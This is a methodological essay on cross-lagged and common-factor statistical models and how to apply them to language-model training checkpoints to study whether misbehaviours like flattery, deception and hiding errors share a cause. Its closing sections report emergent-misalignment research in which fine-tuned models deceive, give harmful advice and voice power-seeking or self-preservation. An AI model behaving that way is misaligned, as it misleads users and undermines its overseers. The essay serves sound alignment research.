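Lasting differences between people can also create cross-lagged effects, through regression to the mean. If someone who is usually high on both X and Y gets one unusually low Y score, their next Y score will tend to be high again, and X will seem to have caused the rise.

*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) showed that such differences can lead to wrong conclusions about whether an effect exists, whether it is positive or negative, and which effect is larger. Cao gives an example with all three errors. Half the variance in each behaviour is stable, and the stable parts of X and Y correlate at −0.5. Half of each temporary deviation carries over to the next measurement, and a deviation in X changes the next deviation in Y by g times its size. Y has no effect on X. The cross-lagged panel model then estimates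 the effect of X on Y as (8g − 1)/15 and the effect of Y on X as −1/15.

| True effect of X on Y (g) | Estimated effect of X on Y | Estimated effect of Y on X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.067 | −0.067 |
| 0.100 | −0.013 | −0.067 |
| 0.125 | 0 | −0.067 |

In the second row, X has a positive effect on Y, but the estimated effect is negative. The estimated effect of Y on X is five times as large, although Y has no effect on X. If the stable parts correlated at +0.5 instead, as we would expect in a positive manifold, both estimates would be +0.067 when g is zero, even though neither effect exists.

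### The random-intercept model

Hamaker and colleagues proposed to separate the stable differences from the temporary deviations. In their random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, each score is the sum of three parts:

score = group mean on that occasion + person's stable level + deviation

The cross-lagged equations then apply only to the deviations. A positive effect of X on Y means that when a person is higher than usual on X, they tend to be higher than expected on Y next time. The stable levels, or random intercepts, may correlate across behaviours but not with the deviations.

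The model needs at least three measurement occasions to separate the parts. According to Usami, 39% of the reviewed studies had only two, and the 2017 vocabulary and reasoning study also had two. The stable part is often large. In a study of Tokyo adolescents, Usami estimated that it made up 25% of the variance in depressive symptoms at age 10, 55% in sleep duration and 75% in body mass index. In data on smoking in films and actual smoking among 4,671 Minnesota adolescents, models with and without random intercepts gave cross-lagged effects that differed in size, statistical significance and sign.

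The random-intercept model solves the problem if stable differences of this kind are the only cause, but it would still find false effects in the worked example of one factor and two imperfect tests. By Cao's equations, the model would fit three occasions of those data perfectly. It would estimate an effect of 0.30 from X to Y and 0.06 from Y to X, in standard deviations of the test scores. These effects are about half the size of the earlier ones but have the same false ordering. The model would also attribute 66% of the variance in X and 37% of the variance in Y to stable levels, although the example contains none, because the factor changes slowly and slow change over three occasions is easy to mistake for a stable level. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024) examine this kind of error in *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component*.

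One remedy is to include a term for measurement error, as an older model called STARTS does. STARTS requires at least four measurement occasions, and Usami notes that stable estimates may require around ten. With fewer, researchers often get impossible results, such as negative variances.

The random-intercept model also assumes that each person's expected scores run parallel to the group's average. This assumption fits poorly when children, or training runs, develop at different speeds. Researchers could give each person a separate trend, but under mutualism the trends are partly a result of the influences they want to find, so separating out the trends would also remove part of those influences. Usami, Murayama and Hamaker raise this problem in *A Unified Framework of Longitudinal Models to Examine Reciprocal Relations*.

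The dynamic panel model, which is common in economics, is closer to the equations of van der Maas and colleagues. It gives each person a separate constant in the cross-lagged equations, so the constant's effects accumulate from one occasion to the next. Differences in resource limits work this way under mutualism. The dynamic panel and random-intercept models are mathematically equivalent if the coefficients stay the same and the process began long before the first test, but not early in development, when the process has just begun.

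### Influences that change over time

Many unmeasured influences last for a while but not permanently. Trouble at school, for example, may last for months and affect a child's mood, sleep and marks at the same time. In a series of checkpoints, a change in the training data could affect many behaviours at once. As *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (2025) explains, models that account for stable differences remain vulnerable to these temporary influences.

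*Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models* (Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues, 2026) reports 960 simulations in which X and Y never affected each other. Each simulation had 10,000 people measured on three occasions. Their scores depended on stable traits and on a shared state, such as stress, that could persist between occasions. The random-intercept model estimated positive effects in both directions whenever the state affected the scores and persisted at all. These false effects were largest when the state was strong and persistent and the traits also had strong effects on the scores. The correlation between the stable traits made no difference, as expected, because the model is designed to remove those traits.

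Sorjonen and colleagues also reanalysed three yearly surveys of 1,856 Dutch teenagers. An earlier study had concluded that low self-esteem and problematic eating each made the other worse. Using a random-intercept model, Sorjonen's team confirmed effects of −0.12 from self-esteem to later emotional eating and −0.08 in the other direction. They then ran the same two checks as in the dispute over the vocabulary and reasoning studies. When they did not control for the outcome's earlier deviation, the effects on change were positive (0.06 and 0.08). In the backwards model, the effects were −0.12 in both directions, although the team expected positive values if the influence was real.

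The simulations are more convincing than the reanalysis. As in the earlier dispute, a genuine influence could fail both checks. Sorjonen and colleagues accept that the alternative models may be just as prone to bias, and that conflicting results do not rule out an influence. But the simulations show that a single changing common cause is enough to produce what mutualism predicts, even in the model researchers adopted to avoid false effects.

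### The dispute over the right question

Some researchers think the random-intercept model is also used for the wrong question. *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) reports their argument that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences, while the model estimates the effects of temporary deviations. A theory that low self-esteem causes depression, for instance, is probably not about self-esteem being slightly lower than usual for a month. Usami describes a related criticism by Lüdtke and Robitzsch, who argue that the model leaves out potentially important causes of differences between people. They also found that it handles unmeasured stable causes properly only under quite limited conditions, and recommend a cross-lagged panel model that includes scores from more than one earlier occasion.

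Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, replies that such defences overlook well-known limitations of the older model. In simulations with realistic assumptions, that model was very likely to produce spurious effects and sometimes underestimated real ones. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* disputes Lucas's recommendation.

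Both sides are partly right about how to test mutualism. In the model of van der Maas and colleagues, adults' abilities correlate because their stable levels do, and those levels result from years of mutual help. The random-intercept model removes these levels, and with them most of what the theory was meant to explain. It does test a real prediction, however, because a temporary deviation in one ability should also affect the abilities linked to it. A positive result is still open to the objections above. A null result may mean only that people's abilities had already reached their stable levels and that most of the remaining variation was noise. The older model uses all the differences between people, but cannot separate those that come from mutual help from the rest.

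Current guidance is to avoid relying on any one model. Usami recommends choosing a main model based on how the data probably arose, then fitting the plausible alternatives to see whether the result holds. Researchers should also measure likely outside causes in advance, especially those that change over time. *How to Deal With Reverse Causality Using Panel Data* favours a cross-lagged model with fixed effects, which allows for any constant difference between people, because it performed well across many simulated conditions. Agreement between models is reassuring only if they have different weaknesses. A common cause that changes over time can look like influence in all the cross-lagged models above, so they may all give the same wrong result.

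### Comparing the accounts on later occasions

A fairer test gives the common-cause account a model of its own instead of treating it as the absence of cross-lagged effects. In a dynamic common-factor model, the factor changes over time and the behaviours follow it:

ηₜ = sηₜ₋₁ + disturbance

yᵢₜ = λᵢηₜ + specific partᵢₜ + measurement error

The part of each behaviour that is specific to it may persist at its own rate, but it does not affect other behaviours. If theory suggests a delay, a behaviour can depend on an earlier value of the shared factor.

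An investigator can fit this model and a mutualism model to the early occasions, then use each to predict the later ones. In the worked example, suppose the investigator fits three models to the first three occasions. The table gives the correlation each model predicts between X on the first occasion and Y on later ones.

| Model | Occasion 2 | Occasion 3 | Occasion 4 | Occasion 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
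| Dynamic common factor (correct) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Random-intercept cross-lagged | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Cross-lagged panel | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The cross-lagged panel model predicts that the correlation will fade faster than it does, because it counts error as rapid change. Its predictions are already wrong at the third occasion. The random-intercept model fits the first three occasions perfectly but then predicts too little fading, because it treats the slow factor as permanent. This error shows up only at later occasions, and it is small enough that detecting it requires hundreds of people.

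A fair comparison must also make the same allowances for both accounts. The two rival models in the table omit measurement error, so their failure is evidence against those models but not against mutualism in general. A mutualism model with measurement error could match the first row exactly. The true levels of X and Y would then correlate perfectly, and the data could not show whether one affected the other. To avoid this, investigators need several separate measures of each behaviour, and behaviours that differ in more than measurement error. They should also allow for lasting differences between people in both models, and specify both models before looking at data from the later occasions.

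With four or more behaviours, the accounts can differ more clearly, because the tetrad rule for a single factor also applies across occasions. For behaviours A, B, C and D,

r(A₁, B₂) × r(D₁, C₂) = r(A₁, C₂) × r(D₁, B₂)

where the subscripts give the occasion. As before, unequal reliability does not disturb the rule. Under the dynamic common-factor model above, neither does a delay of one occasion in some of the behaviours. But if the behaviours form the chain A–B–C–D described earlier, and each neighbour adds 0.1 times its own level between an uncorrelated first occasion and the second, the left side is about 0.01 and the right side is zero. A chain of influences could therefore fail the rule even where every cross-lagged effect looks like the product of a common cause, but detecting such a small difference would take a very large sample or stronger links.

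If all the links are equal, it may be impossible to distinguish the two accounts even with long series. Differences in people's overall level then fade at a single rate under mutualism, and at a mixture of two rates under a common factor, one for the factor and one for the specific parts. But with 16 behaviours that all correlate at 0.5, the specific parts contribute only one seventeenth of the variance in the overall level, so the two models would predict nearly the same scores on later occasions.

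## Applying the designs to language-model checkpoints

The statistical models in the last two sections need scores from many individuals on several occasions. For language models, an investigator can get these scores by training a model many times with different random seeds and testing the checkpoints of each run.

| Study of children | Study of checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Person | One complete training run |
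| Age | Tokens (words or parts of words) seen so far, or training steps |
| Subtest | A set of scenarios for one behaviour, such as flattery |
| Retest | The same kind of test, given to the next checkpoint |
| Differences at birth | Starting weights |
| Home and school | Training data, learning-rate schedule and rewards |
| Population | Runs with the same design, size and data |
| Dropout | Runs that fail, and missing or damaged checkpoints |

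Tokens are a safer measure of a checkpoint's age than steps, because batch sizes can differ between models. The research group EleutherAI originally trained some of its Pythia models with batches twice as large as the others, so those models covered the same data in 71,500 steps instead of 143,000.

### One run counts as one person

A Pythia run has 154 public checkpoints. Each checkpoint is the previous one after a little more training, so the series is like one child tested 154 times. More checkpoints give a finer record of that run but no information about how other runs would have developed.

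Within a single run, almost any two measures that rise during training will correlate. For example, two unrelated measures that grow as t and t² correlate at 0.97 over 20 equally spaced checkpoints (t = 1 to 20). Analysing the changes between checkpoints doesn't necessarily help, because changes can have trends too. The changes in t² and t³ over the same checkpoints also correlate at 0.97.

Real training curves behave in the same way. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured how well their internal representations captured seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment. The curves for different sizes correlated at 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the measure. The models were trained separately, so they could not influence one another. Their curves are similar largely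 because they all learned from the same text on the same schedule, although lasting differences between the seven kinds of information also contribute.

Evidence of influence therefore has to come from differences between runs or from departures from the shared trend. To compare runs, the investigator subtracts the average across all runs at each checkpoint from each run's rates. If the average rates at one checkpoint are 30% for flattery and 12% for deception, a run with rates of 36% and 15% has deviations of +6 and +3 points. The investigator can then estimate the couplings from all the runs' deviations.

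A single run's departures from a smooth trend carry less information than the number of checkpoints suggests, because a run that is above the trend at one checkpoint is usually still above it at the next. If each behaviour's successive departures correlate at 0.9, 154 checkpoints provide only about as much information on how the two behaviours are related as 16 independent observations would.

Subtracting the average also leaves in place differences in how fast runs progress. A run that is slightly ahead of the others will be ahead on every behaviour that is rising at the time, which produces correlations even if the behaviours don't influence each other. Van der Wal's team found such differences when they divided training into phases using statistics of the weights. The smallest models entered the third phase at about step 38,000, give or take 3,500 steps depending on the seed. An investigator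 can check for this by comparing runs at equal training loss (a measure of how badly they predict text) as well as at equal numbers of tokens. But matching on loss could also remove a real common cause, such as general capability, so it is best to report both analyses.

### Public checkpoint series

Several public collections could supply the runs. According to EleutherAI's *pythia 70m* model card, all Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. PolyPythias adds runs with new seeds for the smaller sizes. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes models trained on 25 datasets. The open-source project Marin released the Delphi suite in 2026, described on model cards such as *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes checkpoints from every stage of training.

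| Collection | Parameters | Runs differing only in seed | Stages of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 1 per size | Pretraining |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million | 10 per size | Pretraining |
| DataDecide | 4 million to 1 billion | 3 per size and dataset | Pretraining |
| Delphi | Up to 25 billion | Several at each of the three largest training budgets | Pretraining |
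| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 1 per size | Pretraining to reinforcement learning |

PolyPythias consists of 45 new runs and five existing Pythia runs. Each of the 50 runs has 154 checkpoints, which makes 7,700 in total, about 6,900 of them new. The new seeds change both the starting weights and the composition of the batches.

DataDecide has 1,050 models (25 datasets, 14 sizes and three seeds) and more than 30,000 checkpoints, but only 400 of the training runs are complete. The largest size has three full runs per dataset. Every other size has one full run per dataset, and the second and third runs stop after 25% of the planned training.

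Fewer checkpoints are available from the later stages of training. After pretraining a model on general text, developers usually train it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse responses, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The Olmo 3 release covers all of these stages. For the earlier Olmo 2, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists only six intermediate checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, from steps 60 to 360, plus the final version.

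### Small models with many seeds, large models with one

The collections with many seeds contain small models, which may not show the behaviours of interest. In PolyPythias, models of every size performed at chance on four of the eight ability tests. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) excluded Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed poorly. The same cut-off would exclude four of the five sizes in PolyPythias.

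Pretrained models also lack the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Many of the behaviours Petrova and Burden tested, such as giving in to a user's repeated pressure, only make sense for a model that can hold a conversation. The Delphi models are larger, but they have had no instruction or safety training.

Developers usually train larger models only once because of the cost. Training and post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million. Repeating that 500 times would cost about $1.4 billion.

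Testing a model takes much less compute than training one, so researchers often measure a single model thoroughly. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives this difference in compute as the reason most of its results come from one model. More test episodes make the estimates for that model more precise, but they cannot show how its behaviours would vary together across training runs.

### Fleets of short fine-tuning runs

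An investigator could instead start from one capable model and fine-tune hundreds of copies with different seeds. For example, each copy might receive 500 steps of reinforcement learning from a grader that favours agreeable answers, and the investigator would save a checkpoint every 50 steps. The starting model can already hold a conversation, so the investigator can measure the behaviours from the beginning.

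Fleets of this size are feasible. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports 636 completed reinforcement-learning runs of 500 steps each, across three tasks. At most eight of these runs shared the same task, starting checkpoint and type of reward, so they don't form one large population. But a similar total with a single design would be enough for most of the analyses in this section.

The later stages are also open to outsiders. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers continued training a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model from a public checkpoint through all the remaining stages, saving new checkpoints every 200 to 1,000 steps. Resuming training properly requires the state of the optimiser, the program that updates the weights, and the public files included it.

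The main disadvantage is that runs with a common origin differ less. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the disagreement between small models that shared part of their training. The formula they fitted to the results predicts that runs that split halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully separate runs, and that runs that split with only a tenth of training left disagree about 82% less. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

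Smaller differences are harder to measure. Disagreement here is similar to a variance, so suppose a fleet has only 18% of the usual variance in true scores. A test with a reliability of 0.9 among fully separate runs would have a reliability of 0.62 in that fleet. However, these figures come from continued training on ordinary text. Reinforcement learning might create larger differences, because a few early rewards can change which responses a model tries next. A pilot study could measure how large those differences are.

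A fleet of runs can only show how behaviours develop during fine-tuning. If pretraining has already linked flattery to deception, every copy of the model inherits the link, and the runs might then show that it exists but not how it formed.

### The training signal as a common cause

Rewards can make behaviours correlate even if the model has no internal goal and no behaviour affects another. Suppose a grader rewards flattery and, separately, hiding errors. Each behaviour rises by an average of 20 points during training, but some runs respond more strongly to both rewards than others. If the standard deviation of this response is 10% of the average effect, it adds shared variation with a standard deviation of 2 points to both behaviours by the end of training. If each behaviour also varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, their correlation across runs is 0.5.

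Earlier in training, when the average rise is only 5 points, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.06. The correlation therefore grows during training, as it can when behaviours strengthen each other.

The rewards are a common cause in the statistical sense, but the underlying variable is how exposed and sensitive the run is to an outside signal. Fitting a common-factor model to the scores cannot show whether the factor is this signal or a goal the language model has acquired.

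Investigators can log the rewards in each run and include them in the analysis. This is a large advantage over research with children, where nobody can record everything that happens at home and school. Investigators can also test behaviours that the grader never rewards. These should stay about the same if the rewards act on each behaviour separately. If they rise too, something inside the model probably connects them to the rewarded behaviours. That connection could be a shared drive, a shared skill or a direct influence.

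### Data order, learning rate and model family

When all runs see the data in the same order, an unusual batch can change every run at the same step. Subtracting the average removes this effect if it is equally strong in all runs. When each run has its own order, as in PolyPythias, the batch reaches the runs at different times and acts as a temporary common cause, like the shared states in Sorjonen and colleagues' simulations. The data order is recorded, so investigators can check whether sudden changes coincide with particular batches. The problem may be small in practice, because Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that changing the data order as well as the starting weights increased disagreement by only about 4%.

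The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each step. Most training runs raise it briefly at the start and then lower it gradually. A high rate makes checkpoints noisy, and scores on many tests may improve together as the rate falls. Even if every run uses the same schedule, falling noise can make correlations between runs appear to rise. Ravanbakhsh's team concluded that, because of the schedule, they could not use the public checkpoint collections with several seeds to measure reliably how disagreement changes during training.

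One remedy is to lower the learning rate briefly before each test. Marin did this while training an 8-billion-parameter model, lowering the rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000 over the first 200,000 steps to see how well the model was performing. An investigator could instead copy the model at each checkpoint, train the copy briefly at a lower rate, and test the copy, which leaves the main run undisturbed.

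Combining different model families also creates correlations. Suppose two behaviours are unrelated within each of two families, but one family scores two within-family standard deviations higher on both. With equal numbers of runs from each family, the behaviours correlate at 0.5 in the combined data. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) represents such differences with hidden variables that all members of a family share. Its guarantee of accurate estimates requires many families, so adding more models from the same few would not be enough. In a checkpoint study, it is simpler to analyse each family separately and treat the second as a replication.

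A few failed runs can have the same effect. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias runs had sudden spikes in training loss and performed unusually badly. If two behaviours are unrelated in eight runs, but the other two runs score four standard deviations lower on both, the correlation across all ten is about 0.72. Investigators should therefore decide in advance how to identify failed runs and report the results with and without them.

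### Retesting, dense sampling and exact copies

Checkpoints are easier to test repeatedly than children, who may remember the questions or get better at taking tests. A checkpoint's weights do not change during testing, so its thousandth test starts from the same state as its first. Investigators can give it as many scenarios as their budget allows, and can test it years later for a behaviour that nobody had thought of at first.

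This matters because differences between seeds are small. Magnusson and colleagues found that the accuracy of one-billion-parameter models differing only in seed had a standard deviation of at most about 2 points on most tasks. The table assumes true differences of that size, an average score of 60%, and random error from the choice of questions.

| Questions per test | Reliability | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.5 |
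|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

A test that separates good models from bad ones may therefore be far too short to separate runs of the same model. Van der Wal's team ran into this problem with gender bias, one of the few things they tested that is a tendency rather than an ability. Scores varied widely between seeds, which the researchers attributed to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias. Repeating the same questions averages out randomness in a model's answers, but reducing the error from a poor choice of questions requires adding new ones.

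Investigators can also save checkpoints as often as they like. The public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart after the first 1,000 steps. teys7007 retrained one model and saved it every 50 steps (*Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*) because the public checkpoints were too far apart to show a temporary drop in performance on one task. In the retrained model, the drop reached its lowest point at step 2,850.

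Checkpoints that are very close together need longer tests to measure change reliably. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.9 at every checkpoint. If a behaviour's true level correlates at 0.8 from one checkpoint to the next, the change in its score has a reliability of 0.64. If the correlation is 0.99 because the checkpoints are closer, the reliability of the change is only 0.08. It is better to save many checkpoints and then use a pilot study to choose the spacing for testing.

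Finally, an investigator can copy a checkpoint and train the copies differently. But repeating the same training does not always give the same result, because different hardware settings round numbers differently. Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, retrained a 70-million-parameter Pythia model from its original starting weights. At step 32, the new weights had a cosine similarity of 0.999999 with the published ones (1 means the same direction). By step 1,000, the similarity had fallen to 0.93. Experiments with copies therefore need several copies whose training is unaltered, for comparison.

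### Scoring checkpoints with item response theory

Percentages of correct answers are hard to compare across training, because the same questions can be too hard for early checkpoints and too easy for late ones. Item response theory instead estimates a position on a scale from the particular questions answered correctly. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied it to checkpoints with the model

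P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Fluid Benchmarking first estimated a and b for each question from the results of 102 language models. It then kept these values fixed and estimated θ for 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models. After each answer, the method chooses the question that is most informative at the current estimate of θ. The information in a question is a²P(1 − P). For a question with a = 1.5 and b = 0, this is 0.56 when θ is 0 but only 0.02 when θ is −3, so the question is of little use for a much weaker checkpoint.

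Fluid Benchmarking produced much smoother training curves. The researchers divided the total upward and downward movement in each curve by its overall change, so a steady rise would score about 1. With 50 questions per benchmark, an earlier method of selecting questions scored 19.1 on average, and Fluid Benchmarking scored 6.5.

For behaviour, θ could be a model's tendency to flatter, and b could be how little a scenario invites flattery. Values of θ are comparable across training only if each scenario's a and b are the same for early and late checkpoints, which is a form of measurement invariance. A scenario may violate this if early checkpoints don't understand the request. Investigators can check by estimating a and b separately for early and late checkpoints.

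Each behaviour also needs its own scale, because a single scale for all behaviours would assume the general factor that the study is supposed to test. Hofmann and colleagues also used a separate scale for each benchmark, but because a single scale across benchmarks gave worse results, as did models with several dimensions.

Some checkpoints may still be too weak to answer any of the questions reliably. For these checkpoints, the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer can be more informative than the answer it gives. Marin found that, in the smaller Delphi models, these probabilities improved smoothly while accuracy stayed near chance.

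### Damaged and mislabelled checkpoints

Public checkpoints are sometimes mislabelled. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, planned to test six Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints each. Before using any file, Xun computed its hash, a short code that depends on the file's contents, and required every checkpoint in a series to have a different hash. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed this check because files labelled as different checkpoints contained identical weights. Checking a file's size or confirming that it loads would not reveal this problem, which Xun describes in Appendix A.

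Li traced the same problem through five versions of the model. The first two had no noticeable faults, but the last three contained damaged checkpoint series. In the third version, every checkpoint was a copy of an earlier version's final checkpoint. In the fifth, each checkpoint came in two formats. One format contained the same weights at every step. The other contained copies of the checkpoints from the matching steps of a different model, which EleutherAI had trained on a deduplicated version of the data.

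Such errors would ruin a developmental study. Identical checkpoints would make a behaviour look perfectly stable. Checkpoints copied from another run would be harder to notice, because the series would still develop normally, and the investigator would count one run as two. To catch these copies, the investigator has to compare checkpoints across runs as well as within a series. Hashes alone are not enough, because even a tiny change in the weights gives a different hash, so the comparison also needs a measure of similarity. In Li's audit, final checkpoints from separate runs had a cosine similarity of about 0.45, while a near-copy exceeded 0.99.

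Li also found that the model labelled as trained on deduplicated data was probably trained on the ordinary data, which comparing hashes could not reveal. EleutherAI has been repairing the damaged files and has uploaded checkpoints that users had reported missing for the 12-billion-parameter model. Other collections have similar faults. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) excluded 10 of 40 BLOOM checkpoints because they were duplicates, and nobody could tell which label in each pair was correct.

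### How many runs a study needs

The estimates below are for a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level. They come from standard formulas and assume that the tests have no measurement error. For the couplings, they also assume that the two behaviours correlate at 0.5 and that their earlier scores explain half the variance in later scores. The tetrad rule is the condition on products of correlations that any single-factor model must satisfy. The chain is the earlier example in which each behaviour influences only its neighbours.

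| Effect to detect | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.3 at one checkpoint | 85 |
| Correlation of 0.1 at one checkpoint | 780 |
| Coupling of 0.2 over one interval | 130 |
| Coupling of 0.1 over one interval | 520 |
| Violation of the tetrad rule in a chain whose neighbours correlate at 0.4 | 65 |
| Violation of the tetrad rule in a chain whose neighbours correlate at 0.2 | 360 |

For 227 children and two intervals with equal couplings, the formula used for the coupling estimates gives a 74% chance of detecting a coupling of 0.1. This agrees closely with the 73% that Kievit and colleagues found by simulation.

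Measurement error increases the number of runs needed. For the last row of the table, a reliability of 0.9 would raise the requirement from 360 runs to about 450, and a reliability of 0.7 to about 770. A reasonable plan is therefore about 150 runs to look for strong effects and about 500 to look for modest ones, with a reliability of at least 0.9. More checkpoints per run help if the couplings stay constant, but couplings over shorter intervals are also smaller.

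The public collections fall well short of this for most purposes. With ten PolyPythias runs of one size, an investigator could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.79. If the correlations were the same at all five sizes, combining the runs' deviations from the average for their size would lower this limit to about 0.40.

DataDecide is more promising for the first quarter of training, where it has three runs for every size and dataset. Subtracting the average of each group of three runs leaves 700 independent deviations, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.11. This estimate again assumes that the correlation is the same at every size, and the smallest models would score at chance on many tests. But DataDecide would let researchers study, without training any new models, how abilities develop across a large set of runs.

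### A study protocol

1. Choose at least four behaviours, including one that the training signal does not reward. Write down which pairs should influence each other directly under mutualism, and why.

2. Write at least two different kinds of test for each behaviour, and use more than one judge if language models grade the answers. Estimate the difficulty of the questions on models outside the study.

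3. Choose a starting model that shows all the behaviours at rates well away from 0% and 100%. Use one model family and one size.

4. Train a pilot fleet of about 50 runs. Measure how much the runs differ, how reliable the tests are and how quickly the behaviours change, then revise the number of runs and the spacing of the checkpoints. If runs differ by a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 50%, a reliability of 0.9 needs about 900 yes-or-no scenarios per behaviour.

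5. Fix the analysis before training the main fleet, including the rule for failed runs and the result that would count as undecided. Xun's study is a useful template. It set its decision rules in advance, and when the two main hypotheses met neither set of criteria, Xun reported both as indeterminate.

6. Train about 500 new runs with the same data, learning-rate schedule and reward rules. Vary the seed, and record the data order and the rewards in every run.

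7. Save checkpoints often and select about ten for testing. Compare their hashes and weights within and between runs, and check that the labels match the training records.

8. Test each checkpoint after a brief reduction in the learning rate, and use different scenarios at successive checkpoints. With six behaviours and 900 scenarios for each, the study would need 27 million responses. This is about twice the 13 million or so that Hofmann and colleagues analysed.

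9. Subtract the average at each checkpoint. Check whether the correlations depend on a few failed runs, differences in speed or differences in recorded rewards.

10. Fit a common-factor model, a mutualism model and a model in which only the rewards drive the behaviours. Allow for measurement error and lasting differences between runs in all three. Use the first five or six checkpoints for fitting, and compare how well each model predicts the later ones.

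11. Repeat the study in a second model family. If two of the models predict the later scores equally well, report the comparison as undecided and use branched training to change one behaviour directly.

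## What published checkpoint series show

No published study appears to have fitted both a common-factor model and a mutualism model to the same series of checkpoints. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) comes closest, with an experiment that continued training a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to estimate which benchmarks depend on one another. The patterns were similar from an early and a late checkpoint. Other studies have tracked misbehaviour or internal changes through training for different reasons. Their results are relevant to the two accounts, but nearly all are consistent with both.

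### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning. In the first demonstration, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds two conditions to the definition. The question and the harmful content must both lie outside the subject of the training, and the change must not simply be a loss of ability.

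This looks like good evidence for a common cause, because training on one behaviour changes many others, but mutualism could also explain it. One popular common-cause explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona already latent in the model, and this persona produces all the misbehaviour. The mutualist explanation is that giving users insecure code without a warning is a kind of deception, and a greater readiness to deceive could strengthen other tendencies linked to it.

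The misbehaviour is also less uniform than a single cause would suggest. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and measured eight behaviours before and after. They expressed each change as a fraction of the most the behaviour could have worsened. Averaged over the datasets, deception rose by 0.43 in Gemma-4-31B and 0.45 in Llama-3.3-70B, but discrimination rose by only 0.01 in Gemma and 0.33 in Llama.

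They also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with exactly the same overall rate of misalignment on eight standard questions. In 68% of the 1,317 pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The median of the largest difference in each pair was 0.28, about four times what a different sample of test questions would produce.

These results count against a single cause that fully determines every behaviour, but not against a common factor combined with influences specific to some behaviours, since each dataset could affect some behaviours directly. Domingues and colleagues also used one seed per combination and tested only finished models, so their data don't show how the behaviours developed during training. Some of the unevenness probably predates fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning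 could predict how aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards.

### Task first, misalignment later

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) provides the most relevant checkpoint series. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. Each run lasted about 40 steps, with a checkpoint roughly every five. At the checkpoints, the models completed 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the researchers measured misalignment as the gap between the scores of the secure and insecure versions.

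Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and three more did so with one seed, for a total of seven misaligned runs. In those runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which the gap was not statistically significant. The clearest case is one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, where the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew quickly.

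The 93% figure marks when a test detected misalignment, which may have begun earlier. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base ended with a gap of 1.34 points that did not count as misalignment because scores in that comparison varied too much (p = 0.205), while a smaller gap of 1.02 points in Qwen3-235B did count. The rule also chose the latest checkpoint without a significant gap, so one chance result late in a run could make misalignment appear to start later.

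Another experiment by Schreiber and Goldstein suggests that some models change before ordinary tests detect it. They gave a Qwen3-235B checkpoint that had seemed safe prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. It gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, close to the 52 to 53% for the fully trained model and well above the 21 to 27% for the version trained on secure code. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the early checkpoint was closer to the secure-code version, with a rate of 45% under the "evil" prompt, compared with 36% for the secure-code version and 74% for the fully trained model.

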